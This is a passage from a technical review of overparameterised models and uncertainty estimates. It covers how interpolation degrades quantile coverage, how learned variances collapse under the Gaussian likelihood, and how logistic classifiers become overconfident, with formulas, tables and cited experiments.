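Benign overfitting does not correct the coverage of a quantile either. In the limit, the prediction equals the true mean w\*·x, so with symmetric noise a new label falls below it with probability 50%, whatever the nominal level τ. With normal noise, the fit is 1.28σ below the true 90% quantile at every input. Skewed noise changes the coverage, but not its independence from τ. For example, if the noise is an exponential variable minus its mean, 63% of labels fall below the mean, so coverage is 63% at every τ.

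A non-zero starting intercept does shift the fitted quantile. Let the intercept start at b₀ and the other weights at zero. Gradient descent then converges to the interpolator nearest to that start, and for standardised features the start contributes about

b₀(1 − 1/γ)

to the final intercept. With ten parameters per example, 90% of the starting intercept survives. The predictions at the training inputs still equal the labels, because the other weights change to cancel the offset there. On new inputs this cancellation mostly fails, and the extra change in the weights adds about b₀²(γ − 1)/γ² to the excess error.

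With normal noise, r = σ = 1 and γ = 10, starting at b₀ = 1.28 gives coverage of about 78% for every τ, and starting at b₀ = 5 gives about 98.5% for every τ. The offset comes entirely from the initial value, though a user who saw only one such model's coverage might conclude that quantile regression had learned something about the noise.

### Known noise, ignored fitting error

If the user knows σ, perhaps from repeated measurements with the same instrument, a natural 90% interval for normal noise is ŵ·x ± 1.645σ. This interval would have 90% coverage if ŵ equalled w\*, but it ignores the error in ŵ.

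With standard normal inputs and no intercept, the gap between a new label and the prediction is normal with variance σ² + V. Let z be the multiplier for the nominal level, which is 1.645 at 90%, and Φ the distribution function of a standard normal variable. Then

coverage = 2Φ(zσ/√(σ² + V)) − 1

The table applies this formula to the limiting excess errors of the minimum-norm fit, with σ² = 1. The last column shows how far the interval would have to extend on each side to cover 90%.

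| γ | Excess error, r² = 1 | Coverage, r² = 1 | Coverage, r² = 4 | Distance needed, r² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.09 | 37.9% | 37.4% | 5.48 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 70.2% | 58.9% | 2.60 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 75.4% | 55.1% | 2.33 |
| All weights set to zero | 1 | 75.5% | 53.8% | 2.33 |

When r² = 1, nominal 90% intervals cover about 38%, 70% and 75% of new labels at γ = 1.1, 2 and 10, respectively. At γ = 10, the fit is close to zero, and an interval of the same width centred on zero at every input has almost the same coverage. When r² = 4, coverage is higher at γ = 2 than at γ = 10, because shrinking the fit towards zero loses more signal when the signal is stronger.

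Benign overfitting does help here. If the excess error is only 0.02σ², the interval covers 89.7%. The fitted model's prediction is then a good centre for the interval, though the user still has to supply the width. If the overfitting is not benign, the user also needs to know V.

Coverage can be far lower for the rare training sets with very large label noise. With one training example, two features and σ = 2, the nominal 90% interval covers at most about 25% of new labels whenever the noise that the model fits exceeds 100, even though the training loss is still zero.

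### Coverage below the interpolation threshold

Under-coverage begins well before the model can interpolate. Bai and colleagues prove that even with fewer parameters than examples, when τ does affect the fit, the fitted quantile covers too little. In the proportional regime with a small ratio d/n, and for τ above ½, coverage tends to a value below τ that is approximately

τ − (τ − ½) d/n

At τ = 0.9 with ten examples per parameter, this gives coverage of 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 86%. The inputs are again standard normal and the true quantile is linear, so the model has the right form. The noise can have any distribution, symmetric or not, with a smooth density that is positive at the true quantile.

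The classical theory of quantile regression keeps d fixed while n grows. Coverage then converges to τ, with deviations of order 1/√n. That theory is correct, but it does not predict whether coverage will be above or below τ when a model has many features.

The main cause of under-coverage is error in the weights, which makes the predicted quantile too high at some inputs and too low at others. The effects on coverage do not cancel. Suppose the noise is standard normal, and the predicted 90% quantile is too high by 0.5 at half of the inputs and too low by 0.5 at the other half. Coverage is 96.3% where the quantile is too high and 78.3% where it is too low, which averages to 87.3%. Lowering the quantile reduces coverage more than raising it by the same amount increases it, because the noise density is higher just below the true quantile than just above it.

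Symmetric noise has the same density on both sides of its median, so the gains and losses cancel there. This is why the formula contains the factor τ − ½, and why an interpolator's coverage stays at 50% however inaccurate its weights are.

Bai and colleagues prove a more general version for inputs with a symmetric distribution and noise with a symmetric, single-peaked density. The size of the noise may vary with the input. They show that coverage falls short of τ by at least a constant times the squared length of the error in the weights, provided that this error is small, the intercept is known and τ is above ¾. Unlike the formula above, this result holds for any method of estimating the weights.

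An error in the intercept can raise or lower coverage. For normal noise, quantile regression sets the intercept slightly too low, which adds to the shortfall. For some other noise distributions it sets the intercept too high, which offsets part of the shortfall but never all of it when d/n is small. In the expansion for normal noise at τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, errors in the weights account for about 3.3 of the 4 missing percentage points, and the intercept accounts for the other 0.7. A different noise distribution changes both contributions, but the changes cancel and the total remains (τ − ½)d/n.

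The formula is a straight-line approximation. Gibbs and Candès (2025), in *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions*, conjecture a system of equations that gives the coverage exactly in the proportional regime. Its predictions closely match their simulations with 400 examples and τ = 0.9. Their derivation is heuristic, because pinball loss is not smooth enough for the methods they use to prove their other results.

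The table lists the solution of these equations for standard normal inputs and normal noise, next to the straight-line formula. The last column is for a different method, a two-sided interval around an ordinary least-squares fit, whose width is set from the training residuals. The nominal level is 90% throughout.

| d/n | Quantile, straight-line formula | Quantile, full equations | Interval from training residuals |
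|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 85.7% | 86.1% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 65.5% | 58.9% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 51.9% | 13.1% |
| Approaching 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Both quantile columns end at 50%, which is the coverage of an interpolator. The dependence of coverage on τ therefore declines gradually and disappears at the threshold.

The residual column follows from two variances. With d below n, a training residual has an average variance of σ²(1 − d/n), while the error on a new label has variance σ²/(1 − d/n). The ratio of their standard deviations is 1 − d/n, so coverage is

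2Φ(z(1 − d/n)) − 1

At d/n = 0.5, training residuals are half as large as errors on new data. This ratio reaches zero at the interpolation threshold, which agrees with Barber and colleagues' finding of zero coverage from that point on.

A ridge penalty keeps the training residuals from being zero, but they are still too small to give intervals the right coverage. Each one is a shrunken version of the error the model would make on that example if it had not trained on it. Gibbs and Candès prove that for ridge regression with a fixed penalty, intervals from training residuals under-cover by an amount that does not vanish as n and d grow together. In their simulations, the shortfall was already visible with 200 examples and 10 or 20 features.

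### Simulations of quantile regression

Bai and colleagues tested their formula in 2021 with 100 features, a true weight vector of length 1 and normal noise of variance 0.25. They varied d/n from 0.02 to 0.5 (5,000 to 200 examples) and τ from 0.5 to 0.98. For each combination, they generated eight data sets and ran 50,000 steps of subgradient descent. They didn't need a test set because the coverage formula with F, V and b gives the exact coverage of each fitted model.

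The simulated coverage agreed very well with the exact limit. The straight-line formula was accurate for almost all ratios at τ = 0.8, but only for small ratios at τ = 0.9 and 0.95. All of these simulations had at least twice as many examples as parameters, so they support the formula for d below n but don't test the claim of 50% coverage in the overparameterised case, which is supported by the proof.

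*Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) simulated the same kind of data with 300 examples and τ = 0.9, repeating each setting 100 times. With one feature, about 10% of new labels exceeded the fitted quantile, as intended. The share was visibly higher with 15 or 30 features, and more than 20% with 90. The straight-line formula predicts 12%, 14% and 22% for 15, 30 and 90 features, and the full equations give 24% for 90.

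Requesting a higher level compensates for undercoverage only up to a point. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage stayed below 90% at ratios above 0.1, even when the requested level was close to 100%.

### Neural networks and real data

In 2021, Bai and colleagues also trained quantile models on six real data sets: crime rates in US communities, bike rentals, a school experiment in Tennessee (STAR) and three rounds of a US medical expenditure survey (MEPS). They used a linear model, networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 512 units, and a network with 512 units per layer in which only the last layer was trainable. The table shows the percentage of test labels below the fitted 90% quantile, averaged over eight runs.

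| Data set | d | n | Linear | Last layer only | Width 64 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 63.1 |
| Bike | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 88.8 | 87.7 |
| STAR | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5 | 88.1 | 83.1 | 69.7 |
| MEPS 19 | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 78.6 |
| MEPS 20 | 139 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 86.5 | 80.8 |
| MEPS 21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 83.8 | 73.1 |

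In this table, d is the number of input features, not parameters. The linear model has one parameter per feature plus an intercept, and its results fit the theory. Only Community has a d/n large enough to matter, about 1/16. The formula predicts 87.5% coverage there, and the measured value was 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

Larger networks had lower coverage on every data set. On Community, the width-512 network has about 315,000 parameters, or nearly 200 per example, and its coverage of 63.1% is much closer to 50% than to 90%. The experiment does not establish that the 50% theorem explains this neural network's low coverage.

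Bai and colleagues report test coverage but not training loss, so their table doesn't show whether any of the networks interpolates. Some are unlikely to fit the data exactly because they have fewer parameters than examples. The network with a trainable last layer adjusts only 513 parameters, which is too few on every data set, and the width-64 network has too few on Bike and MEPS 20. The width-512 network is overparameterised on all six data sets, but it had only 1,500 passes through the data, with a step size that fell in two stages and then stayed fixed. With pinball loss, a fixed step size usually leaves the predictions fluctuating around the labels instead of matching them exactly.

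The results at other nominal levels suggest that the width-512 network had not reached a limit that is independent of τ. On the Community data set, its coverage was 56.2% at τ = 0.8, 63.1% at τ = 0.9 and 74.4% at τ = 0.95. A linear model trained from zero initialisation to interpolation would have the same coverage at all three levels. The comparison is not conclusive, because a nonlinear network could reach different interpolators for different values of τ. The cautious reading is that networks with more capacity overfit more and under-cover more, and that on small data sets they had lost much of the requested margin by the time training stopped.

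Bai and colleagues also tested whether coverage is too low on real data because the true quantile is not linear. They fitted a linear model to MEPS 20, used it to generate artificial labels with normal noise, and ran quantile regression on both sets of labels with fewer training examples. At d/n = 0.2, coverage was 87.2% with the real labels and 87.0% with the artificial ones, so nonlinearity was not the main cause.

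Both numbers are well above the 82% that the formula predicts, so the formula overstates the size of the effect here, though it predicts the right direction. The linear model is correct by construction for the artificial labels, so a misspecified model cannot explain the gap. The survey's inputs may be too far from the normal distribution that the theorem assumes, or training may have stopped before reaching the minimum of the loss.

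In 2025, Gibbs and colleagues checked quantile coverage on the Communities data and on a data set about how often readers share news articles. They trained linear quantile models on 400 Communities examples with random subsets of up to 99 features, and on 200 news examples with up to 55. They formed 90% intervals from the 5% and 95% quantiles. As they added features, the coverage of the uncorrected intervals fell further below 90%. This extends the finding to two-sided intervals on real data, but only for linear models with several times more examples than features.

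## What happens when the model also learns the size of the noise?

Instead of quantiles, a model can predict a mean and a variance for each input, which together give an interval at any nominal level. Such models are usually trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Unlike squared and pinball loss, this loss has no finite minimum at zero residual, so if the model is flexible enough to interpolate, its predicted variances at the training inputs shrink towards zero.

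### The Gaussian likelihood

Let μ(x) be the predicted mean, v(x) the predicted variance and r = y − μ(x) the residual. Leaving out a constant, the loss on one example is

½ ln v + r²/(2v)

For a target y, a model that predicts a mean μ and variance v has the Gaussian loss ½ log v + r²/(2v), up to a constant, where r = y − μ is the residual. The first term falls as the model becomes more confident, and the second is large when the squared residual is large relative to v. The derivative of the loss is (v − r²)/(2v²) with respect to v and −r/v with respect to μ.

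The slope in v is zero at v = r², so the best variance for a single example is its own squared residual. If many examples share one variance, the best value is their average squared residual, which is a reasonable estimate of the noise when the model has few parameters. An overparameterised model can fit a separate variance to every training example and also make every residual zero.

### Variance collapse

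The table gives the loss on one training point for three residuals and three predicted variances.

| Predicted variance | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −1.80 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| 0.0001 | 45.39 | −4.11 | −4.61 |

With a residual of 0.1, the best variance is 0.01. A variance of 0.0001, or a standard deviation of 0.01, would put the label ten standard deviations from the prediction and make the loss very high. If the residual shrinks to 0.01, 0.0001 becomes the best variance. Each tenfold reduction in the residual lowers the best variance a hundredfold and the lowest achievable loss by ln 10, or about 2.3. At zero residual there is no best variance, because a smaller one always gives a lower loss.

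The slope in v is then 1/(2v), which is 0.5, 50 and 5,000 for the three variances. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that the collapse therefore accelerates as the variance shrinks. Many networks output ln v instead of v. The slope with respect to ln v is ½ at every variance, so v shrinks exponentially and never stops shrinking.

When the mean is a separate linear model that starts at zero and its residuals vanish, it still converges to the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ.

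The learned variance can also be meaningless away from the training data. In the one-point example, with input (1, 2) and label 5, let the model predict the variance v through ln v = u·x, with u starting at zero. Once the residual is close to zero, u moves along −(1, 2) without limit. The predicted variance then goes to zero at (1, 2) and (1, 0), stays at 1 at (2, −1), and goes to infinity at (−1, −2). If σ = 2, the true noise variance is 4 at all of these inputs.

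### When a large variance stops the mean from being learned

The opposite failure occurs because the slope −r/v is small when the predicted variance v is large. If v has adapted to r², the slope has size 1/|r|, so the examples with the largest errors have the least influence on the mean. For two examples with residuals 1 and 0.01, the first has 100 times the influence of the second under squared loss, but only one hundredth of its influence under the likelihood with matched variances.

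*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a sine wave of height 0.4 and noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared loss reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. When trained with the likelihood instead, it had still not learned part of the curve after ten million updates.

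The network first learned roughly a straight line and a variance large enough to cover the oscillations, as if they were noise. It then began to fit the curve from one end. The variance fell there, which gave the examples at that end more weight and the rest less. An example in the unfitted part ended up with about 1/100,000 of the total weight, compared with 1/1,000 under equal weighting.

The true mean still minimises the expected loss, so the bad fit is a failure of optimisation. In *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) add that the loss can have poor local minima. Their example has 100 labels around 2 with standard deviation 0.5, and 100 labels around 5 with standard deviation 0.1. The model fits a separate variance for each group but a single mean for both. The loss has one minimum near 2 and another near 5. It is lower at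 the one near 5 by about 0.8 per example, but gradient descent that starts near 2 will not find that minimum.

Jointly trained networks do not always have this problem. Jordahn and colleagues trained several kinds of network until the mean stopped improving on held-out data, and the jointly trained networks predicted about as accurately as those trained to predict only the mean. They suggest that other researchers may have stopped training when the validation likelihood was best, before the mean had converged. Stopping too early can't explain the sine example, where ten million updates were not enough.

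### Two penalties and five phases

A natural remedy for both failures is to penalise the parameters θ of the mean network and φ of the variance network. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, write the penalised loss as

ρ × (average likelihood loss) + (1 − ρ) × [q‖θ‖² + (1 − q)‖φ‖²]

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the data relative to the penalties, and q is the mean network's share of the total penalty. (The paper calls this share γ, but in this report γ stands for d/n.) As ρ and q vary, the fits fall into five groups, which the paper calls phases by analogy with physics.

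| Penalties | Fitted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong on both | Constant | Constant |
| Moderate, mostly on the mean | Constant | Larger where residuals are larger |
| Weak overall, or weak on the mean | Passes through nearly every label | Close to zero |
| Weak overall, almost all on the mean | Does not overfit | Matches each squared residual |
| Intermediate | Follows the trend | Follows the noise |

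To separate these effects from the choice of architecture, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions, and the weight penalties with penalties on the functions' average squared slope. Physicists call this kind of description a field theory. Its equations imply that the penalties act more strongly where data are sparse. Without penalties, the equations have no solution, because the slope of the loss in μ is zero only if r = 0, and its slope in v is zero only if v = r², so the variance would have to be zero.

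Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues later extended their theory in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025). They prove that the objective is unbounded below if only one of the two functions has a penalty, and that a solution exists if both have penalties and 1/v has an upper limit.

A mean that fits every label exactly has a finite slope penalty, and a constant variance has no slope penalty, so shrinking that variance toward zero lowers the objective without bound. The same can happen in networks if the final bias of the variance network has no penalty. The well-behaved fits in the intermediate phase are then only local minima.

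For the 2023 paper, the group trained networks with three hidden layers on simulated data sets of 64 examples and on four standard benchmarks: concrete strength, house prices, power plant output and yacht resistance. They tried 22 values each of ρ and q, with six runs per combination. The phases were arranged the same way on every data set, often with sharp transitions, and numerical solutions of the field theory looked similar. The boundaries between phases varied in location, which the theory does not predict.

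In these experiments, the line ρ = 1 − q crossed the intermediate phase. A modeller can therefore search along that line with N fits instead of searching the whole grid with N².

### Repairs during training

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by v^β and treat this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The slope in μ becomes −r/v^(1−β). Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary likelihood, and β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared loss. They recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point. On a task of predicting how a robot arm moves an object, the root mean squared error (RMSE) fell from 0.00163 at β = 0 to 0.00096 at β = 0.5.

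Seitzer and colleagues compared the losses on 12 benchmark data sets. RMSE was statistically indistinguishable from the best on 5 data sets with the ordinary likelihood, 7 with β = 0.5, 9 with β = 1, and all 12 with squared loss. Reweighting thus recovers only part of the lost accuracy. It also doesn't prevent variance collapse, because at zero residual the slope in v is 1/(2v^(1−β)), which is still positive, so gradient descent keeps shrinking v.

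Sluijterman and colleagues revisit the advice Nix and Weigend gave when they introduced these networks in 1994, which was to train the mean first with a fixed variance and then train both. This warm-up fixed the sine example, and so did penalising the variance more strongly than the mean, even without a warm-up. For an interpolating model, however, a long warm-up brings the residuals to zero before the variance starts to adapt, so the collapse begins as soon as it does.

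Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, consider networks whose mean and variance outputs share their early layers. They multiply the mean's gradient by v, which turns it into the gradient of squared loss, and they stop the variance's gradient from reaching the shared layers. The mean is then trained exactly as it would be in a network that predicts only the mean, so learning the variance can neither harm nor improve the predicted mean. The table shows some of their results as RMSE on labels scaled to variance 1.

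| Data set | Ordinary likelihood | Reweighted, β = 0.5 | Stirn and colleagues (same as mean only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.304 |
| Concrete | 0.315 | 0.269 | 0.265 |
| Naval | 0.533 | 0.159 | 0.025 |
| Yacht | 0.657 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The learned variances were less reliable. On Boston housing, the average log-likelihood of held-out labels (higher is better) was −17.4 for the method of Stirn and colleagues, −12 for β = 0.5 and −2.0 for the ordinary likelihood. A constant variance of 1, roughly ten times too large, gave −0.97 and also beat all three learned variances on the concrete data. The variance is still learned from training residuals, so correcting the mean's gradient does not fix it.

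Wong-Toi and colleagues compared their penalty search with reweighting at β = 0.5. They reported mean squared errors of 0.11 for the search and 15 for reweighting on concrete, and 0.01 and 340 on yacht. These gaps are probably due to unstable training of the baseline, since the same loss had mean squared errors of only 0.07 and 0.0005 in the table above, after converting from RMSE. On house prices the search had an error of 1.22, which is worse than the error of about 1 from always predicting the average label.

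The search also did better on solar flux from a climate simulation, with 0.29 against 0.49. That test had ten million training examples and about 160,000 parameters per network, so it was not overparameterised.

### Fitting the variance after training

Jordahn and colleagues object to penalising the mean. They question whether preventing interpolation is the right way to protect the variance, given double descent, and note that tuning penalties is often infeasible for large models.

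A ridge penalty can make the mean more accurate even when double descent occurs. For standardised features with γ = 2 and r² = σ² = 1, where r² is the squared signal length, the best penalty gives an excess error of about 0.78, compared with 1.50 for the minimum-norm fit. But the ridge fit's training residuals are still only 56% as large as its errors on new data. A variance learned from them would be about a third of the correct size, and a nominal 90% interval would cover about 64% of new observations.

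The method in the 2026 paper trains a network to predict the mean alone, freezes it, and fits the variance on held-out examples, whose residuals are not zero. For each of several layers, it fits a separate variance as a weighted sum of the values in that layer's internal representation, passed through a function that keeps the result positive. It then averages the resulting normal distributions.

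It uses several layers because the last one may not contain the information needed to predict the variance. If the mean depends only on one feature and the variance only on another, a network trained to predict the mean can discard the second feature. In most of the experiments, the last layer had kept the information, but a weighted sum could not extract it.

Jordahn and colleagues tested 13 prediction targets: ten molecular properties from the QM9 data set, age from face photographs (UTKFace), California house prices, and song release years. The five baselines were a constant variance, the ordinary likelihood, a version of it with different output parameters, the reweighted likelihood, and the method of Stirn and colleagues. To make the comparison fair, they multiplied each baseline's variances by a constant fitted on the same held-out data. The table shows the negative log-likelihood on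 test data, where lower is better.

| Target | Ordinary likelihood, not rescaled | Ordinary likelihood, rescaled | Best rescaled baseline | Variance fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital energy (HOMO), QM9 | 281 | −1.94 | −1.94 | −1.96 |
| Internal energy (U₀), QM9 | 28.5 | −2.93 | −2.98 | −3.46 |
| Age from photographs | 27.4 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.25 |
| California house prices | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
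| Release year of songs | 3.43 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The first column shows variance collapse in modern networks. Correcting the variances with a single constant fixed most of the harm, because the collapsed variances often still ranked the inputs correctly. Collapse did much less harm to the house-price and song models, perhaps because their training stopped before they interpolated.

Fitting the variance afterwards gave the best average likelihood on 10 of the 13 targets. The advantage over the best rescaled baseline was often small, which suggests that the held-out data matter more than the method. For one molecular energy target, 200 held-out examples (about 0.2% of the training set size) were enough to beat the baselines.

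The method also works on models that take too much compute to retrain. The paper applied it to UMA and AllScAIP, two networks trained on 100 million molecules, using 10,000 held-out examples. A constant variance fitted to the same examples gave a negative log-likelihood of 0.29 for UMA and −0.35 for AllScAIP. The method lowered these to −1.36 and −1.94 without changing the predicted means.

A model with a good likelihood can still miss its nominal coverage. Averaged over the 13 targets, nominal 90% intervals covered 94.3% of test labels with the new method, 93.7% with the rescaled ordinary likelihood and 88.0% with the rescaled method of Stirn and colleagues. At a nominal level of 99%, the figures were 98.8%, 98.0% and 91.1%. The rescaled ordinary likelihood covers too many labels at 90% and too few at 99%, as expected if large errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

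## Are interpolating classifiers overconfident, and is overparameterisation the cause?

With logistic loss, as with the Gaussian likelihood, a flexible enough model can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain. When the training data are separable, as they generally are with more parameters than examples, the weights grow without bound and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, even where the labels are noisy. Overparameterisation therefore contributes to overconfidence, but it is not the only cause, because logistic regression is overconfident even with far more examples than parameters.

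### Longer weights, more extreme probabilities

A logistic model gives the label +1 probability S(w·x), where w·x is the score and S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Doubling the weights doubles every score, which leaves the predicted classes the same but moves the probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

Suppose the true probability of +1 at some input is 73.1%, which corresponds to a score of 1, and the only training example there has the label +1. The table shows the effect of scaling up the fitted score.

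| Fitted score | Stated probability of +1 | Training loss | Expected loss on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.665 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.351 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 2.689 |

The training loss falls from each row to the next, while the expected loss on new labels rises. About 27% of new labels at this input are −1, and the loss on each of them is roughly equal to the score. The expected loss therefore eventually grows in proportion to the length of the weight vector.

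This takes fewer steps than the logarithmic growth of the weights might suggest. At the training examples nearest the decision boundary, the score after k steps grows like ln k, so the predicted probability of the wrong class shrinks roughly like 1/k.

### Calibration at convergence

Wu and colleagues prove that this growth makes overparameterised logistic regression with noisy labels poorly calibrated, under certain assumptions. They assume normal inputs with finite total variance and a correct model, P(y = 1 | x) = S(w\*·x). They also assume that the inputs vary in at least n directions, which makes the training data almost surely separable, and that the true score w\*·x has bounded variance, which keeps a constant amount of noise in the labels.

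They define the calibration error of a weight vector w as

E[(S(w·x) − P(y = 1 | x))²]

This is stricter than the usual definition, because even the forecaster who says "30%" every morning has a positive error if rain is more likely on some days than others. The classifier's error rate exceeds the best possible one by at most twice the square root of this calibration error. The calibration error is at most half the excess logistic risk, which is the expected logistic loss minus that of the true weights.

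At convergence, the logistic risk is infinite and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. Both results come from a set of inputs with positive probability, where the true score is moderate and the limiting direction of the weights gives a non-zero score. The true probabilities for these inputs stay away from 0 and 1, but the predicted probabilities go to 0 or 1, so the calibration error does not vanish. The loss on misclassified labels among these inputs grows with the norm of the weights, so the risk diverges.

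The argument holds even when training finds exactly the right direction, which makes the classifier as accurate as possible. If the true score is standard normal, 67.5% of its predictions are correct, but in the limit it assigns each one a probability of 100%. By the strict definition, its calibration error is 0.118, compared with 0.043 for a classifier that always assigns 50%.

### Stopping before convergence

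The same model can be well calibrated earlier in training. In one version of their result, Wu and colleagues stop gradient descent at the first step where its training loss is no higher than that of the true weights w\*. This works because of an inequality that holds for small enough step sizes, every weight vector u and every step k:

‖w_k − u‖²/(2ηk) + L(w_k) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηk)

where L is the training loss. Take u = w\*. Before the stopping step, L(w_k) is still above L(w\*), so the inequality implies ‖w_k − w\*‖ ≤ ‖w\*‖. The weights can then be at most twice as long as the true ones, and the last step adds only a little. Gradient descent has reached a low training loss without the growth that ruins calibration.

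With suitable stopping times, the excess logistic risk and the calibration error both tend to zero as n grows, for every problem that meets the assumptions. The bounds can shrink fairly fast if the true weights have finite length. If the input variances fall like 1/i² and the true weights' contributions to the score fall quickly enough, the excess risk is at most of order n^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so a thousand times more data lowers the bound about a hundredfold.

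However, the stopping rule uses the true weights, which users don't know. Wu and colleagues accept that this is not a practical algorithm and treat their theorem as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time. In practice, a user would have to use held-out data to choose when to stop. The calibration guarantee also requires the logistic model to be correct. If the model is wrong, the bound on the logistic risk can still hold, but it no longer implies anything about calibration.

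A ridge penalty limits the weights in a similar way, and Wu and colleagues note that their upper bounds are easy to adapt to it. With a penalty strength of 1/(ηk), the ridge solution points within 45° of the gradient descent weights at step k, which are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long. Late in training, the two may converge or move further apart, depending on the data set.

Rescaling the final weights would reduce the overconfidence, but it would not restore all of the lost accuracy. Wu and colleagues construct a class of problems in which only a few directions affect the labels, while the inputs vary in somewhat more than n ln n directions. There, every classifier that gets all the training labels right has an error rate above the best possible one by at least a constant times

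1/√(ln n)

Halving this bound requires n⁴ examples instead of n, for example a trillion instead of a thousand. Such classifiers need exponentially many examples to reach a given small excess error, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many under weak conditions. The lower bound applies to this class of problems and does not contradict earlier proofs that maximum-margin classifiers can be accurate in other settings.

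A simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features illustrates the theory. The i-th feature has variance 1/i², and the first 100 true weights are 1 while the rest are 0. Both the logistic risk and the error rate come close to their best values at a suitable stopping time, and both rise as the model begins to fit every training label. The simulation does not measure calibration error directly. A low logistic risk implies good calibration at the best stopping time, but the later rise in risk is only indirect evidence that calibration gets worse.

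According to these results, overparameterisation leads to overconfidence only when combined with long training. Extra parameters make the data separable, but the lower bound on calibration error comes from the growth of the weights, which early stopping prevents without removing any parameters.

### Overconfidence with plenty of data

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove that logistic regression is overconfident even when it has many examples per parameter. The features are independent standard normal numbers, the logistic model is correct, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss without any penalty. In the proportional regime with a small ratio d/n, whenever the model states a probability p above ½, the true frequency is lower by about

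C_p · d/n

where C_p is positive for every such p. By symmetry, stated probabilities below ½ are too low. In the classical limit, where d stays fixed, the gap has order 1/√n and is about equally likely to have either sign. As with quantiles, the classical theory is correct but misses a bias that appears when the number of features is large.

An exact formula shows where the gap comes from. Let r be the length of the true weight vector, R the length of the fitted one, θ the angle between them and G a standard normal variable. Among inputs with stated probability p, the true frequency of +1 is the average over G of

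S( (r/R) cos θ · S⁻¹(p) + r sin θ · G )

An error in either the length or the direction of the fitted vector can cause overconfidence. When r = 2 and the stated probability is 90%, the true frequency is 75% if the vector has the right direction but is twice as long as it should be, 83% if it has the right length but its direction is off by 30°, and 69% if it has both errors.

With r = 1, the constant C_p is about 1.3 at p = 0.9. A predicted probability of 90% is therefore too high by about 1.3 percentage points with 100 examples per parameter, and by about 7 points with 20. Most of this gap comes from random error in the weights, which turns the fitted vector away from the true one and lengthens it.

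Bai and colleagues simulated data with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The model was overconfident at every sample size, more so with less data, and the average curves closely matched the theory. They also trained a five-class version on 25,000 photographs with 3,072 features each. It was overconfident on the true labels and even more so on artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model, so the overconfidence does not depend on the model having the wrong form.

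The shape of the logistic function also matters because it is concave for positive scores, so errors in the score that average to zero still lower the average probability. Bai and colleagues consider other increasing functions that turn scores into probabilities, each trained with a matching loss. If such a function is concave at the score it maps to a probability p above ½, the classifier is overconfident at p once d/n is small enough.

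A function that is convex near zero can give underconfidence instead. Their example is

½ + (t − sin t)/(4π) for scores t between −2π and 2π

and 0 or 1 outside that range. In the simulation, this classifier was underconfident only for stated probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. Underconfidence can't occur at every level above ½, because an increasing function that levels off at 1 must be concave somewhere. The example shows that overconfidence is not universal, but the logistic model remains overconfident at every level.

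These theorems rule out overparameterisation as a necessary cause of overconfidence. They do not isolate the effect of the number of parameters, because in a plain linear model that number equals the number of input measurements, d. Raising d therefore both enlarges the model and makes the estimation problem harder.

Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, show that calibration is possible at any fixed ratio of parameters to examples. They replace each stated probability with the average in the formula above, using an estimate of θ from the data. The corrected probabilities are asymptotically calibrated, and no other function of the fitted score comes closer to the true probabilities. In one illustration, they apply this correction to logistic regression with a ridge penalty, using 1,000 examples and 2,000 features. If the fitted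 direction is poor, with θ close to 90°, the corrected probabilities are all close to the overall frequency of +1, so the predictions are uninformative but need not be overconfident.

### Separating model size from input dimension

A random features model passes each input through a layer of fixed random weights and a nonlinear function, and trains only the weights on the resulting features. The number of parameters can therefore vary while the inputs stay the same. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) derives the model's calibration in the limit where the numbers of examples, parameters and measurements per input grow together. Its main case has twice as many examples as measurements per input, and labels so noisy that even predictions from the true probabilities would have an error rate of about 33%.

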